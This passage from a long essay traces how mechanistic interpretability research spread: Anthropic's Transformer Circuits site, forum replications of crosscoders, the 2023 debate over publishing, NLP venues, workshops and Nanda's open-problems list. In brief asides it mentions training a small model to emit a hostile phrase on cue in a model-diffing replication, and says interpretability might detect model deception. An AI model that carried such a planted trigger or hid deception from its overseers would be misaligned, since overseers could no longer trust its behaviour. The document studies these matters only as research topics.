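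The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The α term favours explanations in which only a few features affect the prediction. The β term penalises a reconstruction that omits activity relevant to the prediction. In a quick trial on a one-layer model, the resulting features looked about as good as ordinary ones, but the team did not consider this conclusive. The team expected to leave the idea alone for a few months and suggested that someone else might investigate it in the meantime.

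It is unclear whether any outsider did, or whether anyone took up the six problems from January. Neither post gave people a way to register interest or report back, so nobody can tell from the site how many people worked on the problems. The team itself later returned to something close to the second problem, and in July 2025 it published a method for explaining attention patterns in terms of features.

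Adoption of the team's methods is much easier to document. An open-source replication of crosscoders, a tool for finding features that persist across layers or models, appeared on 27 October 2024, two days after Anthropic's note. GreaterWrong's *transformer circuits*, a listing of posts from the discussion forum LessWrong, includes the replication. In July 2026 the team introduced the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. *The Residual Stream* (2026), the blog of Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, covered it four days later.

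The example of the forty researchers suggests one reason why methods might spread more easily than problems. Researchers who adopt a method that Anthropic has just published can expect its team and many of its readers to be interested in the results. They start without that audience if they choose a problem that the team has said it will probably not work on. But part of the difference may be that the spread of methods is easier to trace. People who replicate a paper usually name it in their title, while someone who studies a simple attention circuit need not mention the list that suggested it.

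### Comments and other people's research

The Distill thread's editors had planned to publish expert comments next to the articles, but almost none appeared. Anthropic's team got more comments on *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which it built tiny networks that store more features than they have neurons. The paper appeared with comments and replications from outside researchers, several of whom the team had invited. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, reproduced many of the experiments and found that some results looked quite different with other activation functions, the rules by which neurons turn inputs into outputs. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, repeated several of the experiments and got the same results.

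Publishing replications alongside the paper, rather than on someone's blog, let every reader see that others had checked the work and assume that other readers had seen this too. However, the team decided whom to invite, and people who have already discussed a project with its authors are unlikely to be its harshest critics.

Comments that arrived long after publication were easy to miss, so the January 2024 update included a digest of recent comments on the team's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*. The papers received some outside scrutiny, since some of the comments the site publishes come from people who reviewed early drafts.

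The updates also had a section called "Research By Other Groups". In April 2024 the team summarised four projects there, which it described as a selection of work likely to interest readers of its own papers. One was awkward for Anthropic, which had by then made sparse autoencoders its main tool. Gurnee had replaced the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an old and freely available language model, with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. This changed the model's predictions considerably more than random errors of the same size did. The team reported the result prominently, listed possible explanations and described relevant experiments of its own.

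Anthropic's researchers also took ideas from outsiders' posts. The site's January 2024 note on superposition in attention heads referred to earlier work by Larson and by Greenspan and Wynroe.

Outsiders whose work interested the team sometimes joined it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of November 2025 lists Gurnee as an author. Such hiring made sense for the company and probably improved the team's research, but it also left fewer independent researchers to check Anthropic's claims.

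### Seventeen of about fifty jobs

In the April 2024 update, Olah, Carter and colleagues estimated that the world had "perhaps 50" full-time positions focused on mechanistic interpretability. Their team had 17 people, about a third of the total. It had hired 10 people in 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially into 2025.

The figure is rough and comes from a post about job openings by the field's largest employer. It leaves out students and academics who spent part of their time on the subject, and many of the people who wrote forum posts and replications had no full-time position. Rob Wiblin's estimate of potentially hundreds of people is for 2025 and probably rests on a wider definition. But even if there were 100 positions in 2024, one company had about a sixth of them.

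This gave readers a practical reason to follow the site. Students who hoped to work in interpretability could learn what the biggest employer was interested in, and sometimes whom it was hiring. Those who wanted a job at Anthropic would have paid attention to its research topics even if they preferred others. The site would then have drawn people to the same topics partly because of the jobs, so a group that copied its format but had no jobs to offer could not expect the same response.

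### One company in charge

Distill had reviewers and tried to find someone independent to handle articles by its own editors. Anthropic's team has no such obligation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of April 2025, a note by Chen and Lindsey names two editors, Jermyn and Batson, both members of the team. Such editors can catch mistakes and improve the writing, but they have the same employer as the authors and often the same assumptions.

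Outside researchers had less access to the models as the team moved from toy models to commercial ones. Everyone in the Distill thread could study the same neuron in InceptionV1, but Anthropic's researchers have published findings about Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights the company does not release. If they report that representations of emotion influence the outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an outsider can look for something similar in another model, but failing to find it would not show that Anthropic was wrong about Claude.

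The team's choice of what to look for also reflects the company's interests. When it listed features from an eight-layer model in January 2024, it warned that it had been searching for ones relevant to safety, so the list was "very much not a random sample". A reader who sees only the examples could conclude that most of a model's features concern violence and strong emotion. The team's choice of topics can skew readers' impressions in the same way, on a larger scale. Outsiders have argued about whether the company pushes the team towards work that would help it build more capable models, but both sides have largely been guessing.

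Anthropic's defenders can point to how much the team shares about its methods. In April 2024 it published its full recipe for training sparse autoencoders, including the learning rate and batch size. Outsiders have used such descriptions to test Anthropic's methods on models that anyone can download. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the start-up Goodfire took the technique that Anthropic had applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained its own version on GPT-2 Small. It chose a task in which the model completes a range of years with an end date later than the start. Other researchers had already worked out the circuit for this task, so Goodfire could compare its results with theirs. This is a good test of the method, but it cannot confirm what Anthropic found in Claude. For that, Anthropic would have to release the model or give independent researchers access to it.

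Some of the team's later work avoids the problem. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026) studies a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights, which the team trained on openly licensed text, and describes the training in detail. Interference weights are useless or harmful connections that exist only because the model has squeezed many features into too little space. For example, one strong connection in this model promotes the ending "utions" after the letters "IN", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

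To find such connections, the team rewrote the model as about 331 million direct links between its inputs, features and outputs. Removing the 70 percent of links with the least effect on its predictions increased the error by 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent increased it by 0.1. For comparison, the trained model's error is 3.38 nats. An outsider with modest resources could repeat the study.

### New authors and new subjects

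The team's papers in 2025 were mostly about how Claude carries out particular tasks. In March it published the circuit tracing method, which follows the steps a model takes in response to a single prompt, and a long study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. By October it had reported evidence that language models can sometimes detect their own internal states. The team also continued its older programme. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2025, Olah reworked the ideas of the 2021 paper in terms of features, which the team had not known how to extract when it wrote that paper.

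The 2026 papers focused even less on individual circuits. They covered emotion concepts, a method of training Claude to describe its internal activity in ordinary language, and a small set of representations that Claude can report on and control.

Some of the shorter pieces came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, through which people from outside the company do research with its staff. The June 2026 *Circuits Updates* consisted of a fellows project on sparse autoencoders that average a model's activity over a whole turn of conversation. The October 2026 update presented an improved Jacobian lens by Kola Ayonrinde, who was a fellow, and Jack Lindsey.

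The original lens measures how changes at a middle layer affect the model's output, and averages the result over many positions in many texts. Some positions give very noisy measurements that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey sorted the model's activity into clusters, made a separate measurement for each and learned how much weight to give it, which in practice mostly meant discarding the bad clusters. They also included the R-lens, an improvement that had appeared on LessWrong. They published their full account there too, and released the code and finished lenses.

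The fellowship let people without a permanent job at Anthropic take part, though the company still chose them and decided what to publish. The lens is an example of ideas moving both out of and into Anthropic. The team published a method in July, someone posted an improvement on a forum, and three months later the team built it into a new version that others could download.

### Whether the site still sets the agenda

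The site remains a major source of methods, but by the end of 2026 other groups were changing the field's direction without waiting for Anthropic. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks and now gave priority to research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already announced a similar change on 1 December 2025, when Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Lindsey said that Anthropic's change had taken place over the previous year. The two teams may have reached similar conclusions independently, since both faced the same increase in model capabilities.

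Nick Cammarata, who helped start the field and co-authored the Distill thread, raised a more basic challenge. Now at Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the early evidence for superposition. In his account, the confusing neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 came largely from flaws in the network's design and from weak tools. He found that later improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, made a similar case for language models.

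If Cammarata is right, much of the field spent years building tools to untangle networks that were less tangled than they looked, and Anthropic's site was one of the main places where people had learned to see them as tangled. He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and what he found in one clearer network may not hold for all the others. Anthropic's researchers had not treated superposition as certain either. In April 2024 Tom Henighan compared it with caloric, the imaginary fluid once used to explain heat. He thought that researchers might well disprove the superposition hypothesis, but that it could still lead them to useful results, as the caloric theory had led Carnot to his analysis of steam engines.

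OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Researchers at Anthropic were also re-examining individual neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their research questioned the site's older assumptions but relied on the Jacobian lens, one of the site's newer tools, to work out what each neuron contributed.

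Shone and Dunlap published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, and Cammarata and his colleagues published on Goodfire's site. In 2021 a researcher could follow the main project to reverse-engineer language models by reading only the Transformer Circuits site. A researcher who did the same in November 2026 could easily have missed the debate about whether the site's central hypothesis was correct.

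## The Alignment Forum and the researchers it did not reach

Outsiders who wanted to repeat or dispute Anthropic's work often posted about it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a public discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for research on AI alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act in line with human values.

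### An open site and a selective one

The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in October 2018. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), the designers linked the two sites so that newcomers could learn and take part while established researchers held more advanced discussions. Every forum post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can open an account and comment, and forum members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the forum. LessWrong shows two scores based on readers' votes, one combining both sites and one for forum members.

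Membership is hard to get. In the August 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, the AI Alignment Forum's team estimated that it had 50 to 100 members and did not expect that number to grow quickly. Working in alignment research was not enough to qualify, and several existing members had to be excited about a person's work, partly because each new member would be able to promote posts for everyone else.

Non-members can submit posts to the Alignment Forum for review. The Forum's team promised to decide within three days and to give at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. Some of Distill's authors had waited far longer for a decision. During the review, the post is on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it and the author can revise it.

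These rules suit unfinished results. The team's rule of thumb was that a thought belongs on the forum if a researcher would mention it at a workshop or to a colleague in the lab. The team also hoped that votes would serve as a form of peer review, but they are a weak form because readers can vote for a post without checking it. LessWrong later split votes on comments into two kinds. According to the EA Forum, a related site that copied the feature, readers can show that they appreciate a comment without agreeing with it, and only appreciation counts towards the writer's reputation. Someone can therefore get attention and credit for a rough idea before others agree with it.

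A reply beneath the FAQ explained that the forum set a high bar so that researchers could trust everything there to interest them, even if it missed some good posts. Members could also expect one another to have seen the same posts, which made the forum an anchor outlet for them. But these readers shared an interest in alignment rather than interpretability. The FAQ recommended four introductory series, none of them about interpretability, and a reader later complained about the gap. A linguist who wanted to know how a language model handles grammar had little reason to visit.

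Technical posts did not always draw much discussion either. Of 42 posts that GreaterWrong lists under its Transformer Circuits tag, half had three comments or fewer, and nine had none.

### Chat servers, reading groups and MATS

Some of the conversation took place in chat groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention a reading group on Discord and a Slack workspace for open-source mechanistic interpretability. The organisers of *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4* (2026), a weekend event, told people to find teammates in a channel on their interpretability server. Chat works well for questions too small for a post, but it gives a field no common record, because people who have not joined a server cannot see its discussions and even members have trouble finding old ones.

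Forum readers could teach themselves mechanistic interpretability, but the training programme MATS also gave newcomers a mentor and people to work with. According to MATS, its summer 2024 participants spent ten weeks doing research in Berkeley, and mechanistic interpretability was one of the subjects. One participant co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

### How quickly people replicated results

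The fastest well-documented replication was of crosscoders. A sparse autoencoder reads the activity at one layer of a model, while a crosscoder reads several layers at once, or the same layer in two models, and reconstructs all of them from a single set of features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method on 25 October 2024 in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

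One use is to find out what changes when a company turns a base model, which merely continues text, into a chat model. Each feature gets a separate list of numbers for each model, called a decoder vector, and the length of the vector shows how much that model uses the feature. Writing d for these vectors, researchers compare

r = ‖d<sub>chat</sub>‖ / (‖d<sub>base</sub>‖ + ‖d<sub>chat</sub>‖)

A feature with length 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the chat model has r = 0.9 and belongs almost entirely to the chat model. If the lengths are equal, r is 0.5 and the models share the feature. Lindsey and colleagues found that features fell into shared, base-only and chat-only groups. They called these results very preliminary and did not understand many of the features.

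Two days later, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) reported the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that anyone can download. Kissane and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on 400 million tokens (fragments of text), half of them from chat conversations. About 225 features belonged only to the chat model and about 60 only to the base model. They could not tell whether this imbalance came from Gemma itself or from their training setup.

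Kissane could work so fast because much of the preparation already existed. He adapted Neel Nanda's code for training crosscoders across layers so that it compared two models. The training recipe came from Anthropic's April 2024 update, and the team chose the remaining settings from experience without tuning them. Kissane and colleagues then released their own code, the trained crosscoder and a notebook for exploring it. When a reader asked how one crosscoder could learn from two models, someone explained that it was roughly the same as joining the two models' activations end to end and training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result. In February 2025 a post inviting applications to MATS linked to the replication, which gave applicants a route to working code.

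The replication confirmed a pattern but did not explain it. In a later informal note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that features exclusive to one model tended to activate often and respond to several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret. Kissane and colleagues had noticed that their base-only features were often hard to understand but had looked at only a handful.

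Other responses to Anthropic's work took anything from two days to most of a year:

- **Two days.** On 24 December 2021, two days after Anthropic's team published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Tom Lieberum posted an explanation of part of its mathematics on LessWrong.
- **About three months.** Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated a study from December 2024 on how a model's features change during further training. They posted their results on 22 March 2025.
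- **About ten months.** In February 2026 a LessWrong post argued that cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic had used for circuit tracing in March 2025, have an incentive to learn circuits that the model does not really use.

Soligo and colleagues took longer than Kissane but changed more of the original experiment. They used a model with only 33 million weights, trained on children's stories, and taught it to produce a hostile phrase on cue. They also replaced Anthropic's sparse autoencoders with crosscoders. The main results still held, which is better evidence of the method's robustness than a close copy would have given.

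Two days was therefore exceptional for a replication, which takes more work than an explanation. Only one of the 42 posts under the Transformer Circuits tag, Kissane's, has "replication" in its title. Nobody can work out a typical delay from such posts, because people who try to replicate a result and give up rarely write about it.

### The 2023 dispute over publishing

Some people on the same forums doubted that interpretability researchers should publish all their results. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, set out the arguments and asked several researchers for their views. H3, a proposed alternative to transformer attention layers, helped prompt the discussion. In a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, Chan recalled that people in AI safety had worried on Twitter that H3 was a capabilities advance resulting from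 interpretability research.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought publishing was good by default. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, who can coordinate only if they can see one another's work. Newcomers have no access to documents that circulate among friends, and they need publications to get noticed. Researchers also check their findings more carefully when they expect strangers to read them.

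The main argument against publishing was that people who understand how a system works can improve it more easily. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two papers on more capable models that cited Anthropic's research on induction heads as a core motivation, and the researchers who wrote them had confirmed this. Otherwise, Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability had contributed very little to capabilities. But they expected the danger to grow as the research became more useful, because a tool good enough to make a model safe would probably also help people make it more powerful.

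A contributor named Lucius thought that to detect deception reliably, researchers might have to understand language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. Anyone who understood them that well could probably also build far more capable systems.

Both sides argued from the fact that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that most readers of a widely publicised paper would care more about capabilities. A commenter replied that publishing helps the smaller field more in relative terms. Suppose 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities. A result that saves every interpretability researcher a month moves that field forward by a month. If it also saves a month for one in a hundred capabilities researchers, it moves their field forward by less than a day on average. But if it leads to a better architecture that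 everyone adopts, all 10,000 benefit and interpretability loses its relative advantage. Hobbhahn and Chan believed that a few findings have most of the impact, so several harmless publications would be weak evidence about the next important one.

The researchers consulted disagreed widely about publishing. A contributor who gave only the name Richard wanted almost everything published. Nanda thought the choice of research mattered more than the decision to publish, and that beginners worried far too much about the latter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ideally wanted a large community whose members shared results freely with each other but not with the rest of the world. In the comments, James Payor called Anthropic's work on transformer circuits great but thought publishing it had probably been quite harmful. Nanda replied that such work could draw many researchers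 into useful interpretability research.

Another commenter quoted 1a3orn's argument that secrecy seems harmless only to people who expect one big insight to solve interpretability. If progress depends on good software, secrecy does much more harm, because software improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. The crosscoder replication the following year fits this view, since it relied on code and training recipes that other people had shared.

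Neither side had much evidence. Two commenters gave odds on whether machine learning engineers would include any of Olah's interpretability articles in a list of the ten most useful things to read, but neither reported a survey. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, supports the factual part of the worry by crediting the study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models, but its author sees this as a reason to do more such work.

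A closed community of the kind Soares described would have trouble coordinating, because people who receive a confidential document, like the forty researchers who received the funder's private letters, don't know who else has the information. A trusted group could share a membership list internally, but newcomers would still be left out. As a compromise, Hobbhahn and Chan recommended that researchers first show risky findings to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely. They considered LessWrong and the Alignment Forum the public venues with the highest share of readers who cared about alignment. This gave cautious researchers a reason to prefer the forums to a conference, but posting there also made their work less likely to reach academics in other fields.

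### What NLP researchers had already done

By then NLP researchers already had the BlackboxNLP workshop and their own conference track. The track began in July 2020, four months after Distill opened the Circuits thread, according to a timeline by Wiegreffe (2024). Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many of these researchers had previously struggled to find an audience. Researchers who turned to Distill had the same problem, but the NLP researchers solved it by creating venues within an established field.

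They had also developed many of the methods the newer community later used. One was activation patching, which tests whether a component of a model matters for an answer. A researcher gives the model two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and copies the component's activity from the first run into the second. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably carries information about the location. In a popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Nanda credited activation patching to a paper from that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

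Probing has an even longer history. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's internal activity. NLP researchers used probes from about 2016 and soon found that the results could be misleading. In poorly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A powerful probe can learn the task on its own, so its success doesn't necessarily reveal anything about the model. By 2019 researchers had proposed baselines to detect this problem. Later mechanistic researchers who used probes without reading that work risked repeating the same mistakes.

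NLP researchers had also been publishing on sparse word representations since 2018, five years before sparse autoencoders became popular in mechanistic interpretability. They had been debating since 2019 whether attention patterns explain what a model does.

The newer community also added to earlier work. NLP researchers had described what individual attention heads do, but Anthropic's team explained how pairs of heads combine to continue a pattern, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this excited the older community. The forums also produced new methods, such as the logit lens, which a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies a model's final output step to its middle layers to show what the model would predict at each stage. Academics later used and studied the method.

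### The complaints of 2023

By 2022, both communities were working on language models, and mechanistic researchers were starting to submit papers to conferences. NLP researchers could now see this work, and several complained on social media that mechanistic researchers had ignored theirs. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called a paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations important, but objected that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Michael Saxon wrote that some people studying language models did not meaningfully engage with the NLP literature. Yoav Artzi and Shauli Ravfogel each pointed to particular results that were not new.

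Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected these examples, had both worked in NLP interpretability. They do not estimate how much mechanistic research duplicated earlier work, and a handful of posts is not enough evidence to tell. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report that mechanistic researchers replied that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave a deeper understanding of how models behave. They think the argument led to a productive exchange, although their account relies partly on Saphra and Wiegreffe.

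Some of the separation was a misunderstanding. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic researchers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Belinkov replied to this idea by writing "We are interested!" and inviting people to submit to NLP venues. The BlackboxNLP workshop then held a panel discussion with mechanistic researchers in 2023, where Nanda conceded that his community had begun to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with the specialised NLP ones.

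NLP conferences had made this harder by limiting when authors could post papers online around the time of review. The policy was a serious obstacle for people used to sharing a result the day they finished writing it up. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the conferences, dropped the policy in 2024.

### Formal venues first or anchor outlets first

NLP researchers, the older community, had formal venues first, while the newer community had a few central outlets. The formal venues gave NLP researchers regular reviewing, publications that counted towards academic jobs, a searchable record, and an audience that knew the earlier literature and could spot a badly designed probe. But only people who already attended NLP conferences were likely to notice their work.

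Informal outlets let mechanistic interpretability researchers share work quickly, and newcomers could take part without an academic position. The outlets also focused researchers on a few common topics. For example, Anthropic's results with sparse autoencoders prompted a burst of follow-up work. But researchers sometimes spent time on questions that others had already answered, and academics had trouble finding their work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found only 23 publications for 2024, while a single workshop on the subject received 143 submissions that year.

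Both communities eventually adopted the newer one's name. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this largely to incentives, since a shared name helps students find advisers and funders find people to fund. Alexander Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that pre-doctoral researchers were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at many elite universities discussed the subject over free meals. An NLP researcher who adopted the name could reach these people without changing methods or reading the forums.

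The label "mechanistic interpretability" became a focal point, separate from the outlets that had first made it known. Andreas remarked in 2024 that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to lie mainly in authors' social networks. The label was easy to adopt because nobody had a technical definition strict enough to keep people out.

It is tempting to conclude that anchor outlets work better than formal venues, but too many other things differed:

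- **Money.** Charities had given millions for mechanistic interpretability, and Anthropic paid a large team to work on it. A forum with no grants or jobs behind it might have attracted far fewer people.
- **Motives.** Many newcomers believed that advanced AI could destroy humanity and that understanding it might help prevent this. They would have had a strong reason to join even with a worse outlet.
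- **Timing.** The NLP community formed when language models were much weaker and many machine learning researchers considered language a mere application. When Saphra examined the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as any NLP conference. Mechanistic researchers turned to language models shortly before ChatGPT made everyone interested in them.

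The older community also had something like an anchor outlet in BlackboxNLP, which almost immediately became one of the most popular workshops at NLP conferences. Its participants could expect their colleagues to know about it. Since both communities had a place to meet, comparing them cannot show what would have happened to either without one.

### Into the conferences, 2024 to 2026

Mechanistic researchers have since built formal venues of their own. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place at ICML in July 2024. Its organisers used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know one another's names (ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024). But they kept some of the forums' habits. They accepted clear explanations of existing ideas and opinion pieces as well as research, and did not count acceptance as formal publication, so authors could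 submit the same work to a conference.

The second workshop, at NeurIPS in December 2025, attracted more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third. The third took place at ICML in Seoul in July 2026 and was one of 44 workshops accepted from 247 proposals (ICML, 2026). Submitting to the workshop was slower than posting on a forum, since the organisers set a deadline of 8 May and promised decisions five weeks later, on 12 June (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026).

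In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) reported that submissions more than doubled each time, from 143 at the first workshop to 320 at the second and 801 at the third, which they organised. The venue had room for only about 200 posters, so they accepted some papers as virtual posters.

Not all of this growth came from more people doing careful research. Single-author papers rose from about 9 percent of submissions in 2024 to 24 percent in 2026, and one person was first author of six. Arditi and colleagues ran every paper through an AI-text detector and found that AI-generated text had become much more common, especially in single-author papers. They rejected 59 submissions before review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the references were badly fabricated. But even without single-author papers, submissions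 rose from about 130 to about 600.

Reviewers used AI too. In 2026, the detector flagged the entire text of 17 percent of reviews. Arditi and colleagues compared human and AI-generated reviews of 24 largely AI-generated papers that had received both, and the AI-generated reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. The papers chosen as spotlights were still mostly human writing, and the detector flagged less than a quarter of the text in more than 90 percent of them.

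A regional workshop series, first held in New England in 2024, also grew. For the second workshop, NEMI (2025) invited work on all aspects of interpretability and particularly encouraged graduate students from the region. The third, on 14 August 2026, received more than 100 submissions and attracted nearly 300 people, according to Boston University (2026), which hosted it. Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues organised a workshop called *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at the main computer vision conference, returning the label to the field where Olah had first used it.

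The older community's workshop continued alongside these. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers*, the programme for its 2025 meeting, lists 28 full papers, beginning with a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Barez, Saphra and other researchers from both traditions also wrote a survey in 2026. They describe scattered communities converging under one name, and their overview of methods colours formally published work differently from work without peer review.

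The new workshops have not replaced the forums. Arditi and colleagues posted their analysis on LessWrong, where readers suggested remedies in the comments. One was for workshops to reveal who wrote each paper after review, even if it was rejected, so that people who repeatedly submit careless work would become publicly known for it. A writer's record of posts and votes on LessWrong had served much the same purpose for years.

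## Published lists of open problems and how many were taken up

Newcomers who had read the main papers and joined the chat servers still needed a first project, and the questions that papers leave open are often too vague or too hard for a beginner. In December 2022, Neel Nanda began a series of posts, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, to help beginners find projects. Anthropic's team later posted seven problems for outsiders, but Nanda's list was far longer and came with much more help.

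### Projects for beginners

The series has an introduction, a guide to getting started and nine posts, each on one kind of problem. Some posts concern language models, from toy models with up to four layers to real ones such as GPT-2 Small. Others cover small models trained on algorithmic tasks, superposition, what happens inside a model during training, research tools, image models, reinforcement learning, and the features that language models learn. In each post, Nanda explained why he cared about the area, gave advice and suggested reading, and listed problems graded by difficulty.

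| Grade | Kind of problem | Nanda's estimate of the time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good for a beginner | A few days to two weeks, after some preparation |
| B | Approachable for a beginner, but a substantial project | At least several weeks |
| C | Harder or less clearly defined, and not a good first project | Up to two or three months |
| D | Ambitious, with only a rough idea of what to do | None |

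Nanda called the estimates rough guesses. He gave many problems a range, such as B to C, because they had an easier and a harder version. He also starred the ones he found most exciting. The list favoured problems a beginner could make progress on, so he left out many questions he considered important but could not make concrete.

Two free tools made it easier to start. TransformerLens, Nanda's software library, lets people inspect and change the activity inside a GPT-style model. His website Neuroscope showed which passages of text activated each neuron most strongly in several models.

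Nanda thought newcomers tended to make one of two mistakes. Some put off research until they had mastered every skill, and others expected it to be easy and decided they were unsuited to it when they got stuck. He thought a project that went nowhere was still worthwhile if the person learned from it.

### Sorting a list and adding two numbers

Problem 3.1, graded A, is to train a small transformer to sort short lists and then work out how it does so. Given 4 6 2 9 and a marker, the model should output 2 4 6 9, one number at a time.

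A student might guess that an attention head attends to the smallest number larger than the one the model has just written. If so, after the model writes 4, the head should attend mainly to the 6 and hardly at all to the 2 or the 9. If the student changes the 6 to a 5, the model should write 5 next. The list 4 4 2 9 is a harder test, because a model that followed this rule exactly would skip the second 4 and write 9. If the trained model writes both 4s, the student's explanation is incomplete.

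Someone took up this problem and posted code under the name "one-attention-head-is-all-you-need". Jay Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, a public document for tracking work on Nanda's list, links to the code.

Problem 3.8, graded B, is to work out how a model adds or subtracts five-digit numbers. Nanda had already worked out how a small model adds modulo 113, where counting restarts at zero after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The model represented each number as an angle on a circle and added by combining rotations. He wondered whether a model trained on ordinary addition would do anything similar.

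Ordinary addition is harder because of carrying. For example, 34,567 + 21,433 is 56,000, but 34,567 + 21,432 is 55,999, so changing the last digit of one number changes the second digit of the answer. A model that writes from left to right must therefore compute whether a carry will reach the second digit before writing it. A researcher has to find where in the model this happens.

In October 2023, Philip Quirke posted an explanation of how a small transformer does addition, and the spreadsheet links to it with the note that transformer addition is "now explained". Quirke and Fazl Barez followed it with a paper in 2024. Barez and colleagues cite that paper and another from 2026 among the studies that extended the Circuits programme from images to language models. Academic papers therefore cover an entry on Nanda's list, but the spreadsheet does not show whether Quirke started from the list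 or somebody added the link afterwards. The same uncertainty applies to the linked papers on factual recall, graph problems and automata.

### What a list adds to the papers

A beginner without a list has to read enough to know what others have done, think of an unanswered question and judge whether it would take a week or a year. People are bad at judging this in a field they do not know. Nanda did this work for his readers, and his difficulty grades let them choose a project that fitted the time they had.

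The stars also showed readers what an experienced researcher wanted to see done next. This is harder to learn from published papers, because researchers may have since lost interest in the work they finished. A beginner who chose a starred problem also knew that at least one established researcher would probably care about the result, which matters to anyone hoping to find a mentor or a job.

The nine posts of problems have only 22 comments between them on LessWrong, so readers could not have learned from the comments who was working on what. They could find this in Bailey's spreadsheet. Bailey had wanted a single document that listed all the problems and could be sorted by difficulty, and added one column for finished work and another for people who had started or wanted to start on a problem. Anyone could leave a comment with their name and the date, and Bailey would add them to the spreadsheet.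 Another contributor later made a version in Coda, an online document tool, that was easier to filter.

The spreadsheet helped with a different coordination problem from the one in the earlier example, where forty researchers gained by choosing the same topic. People working from Nanda's list gained by using the same list, but most would have preferred a problem that nobody else was solving, unless they wanted a collaborator.

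If forty people each choose one of the 200 problems at random, the chance that a given person shares a problem with someone else is 1 − (199/200)<sup>39</sup>, or about 18 percent. If all forty choose from the same 20 easy problems, the chance rises to 1 − (19/20)<sup>39</sup>, or about 86 percent. A tracker is therefore most useful for the easy problems, but it prevents duplication only if people check it. In April 2025 somebody signed up for five-digit addition in the cell next to the link to Quirke's explanation, though they may have wanted to extend it.

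### Twenty-nine problems in two years

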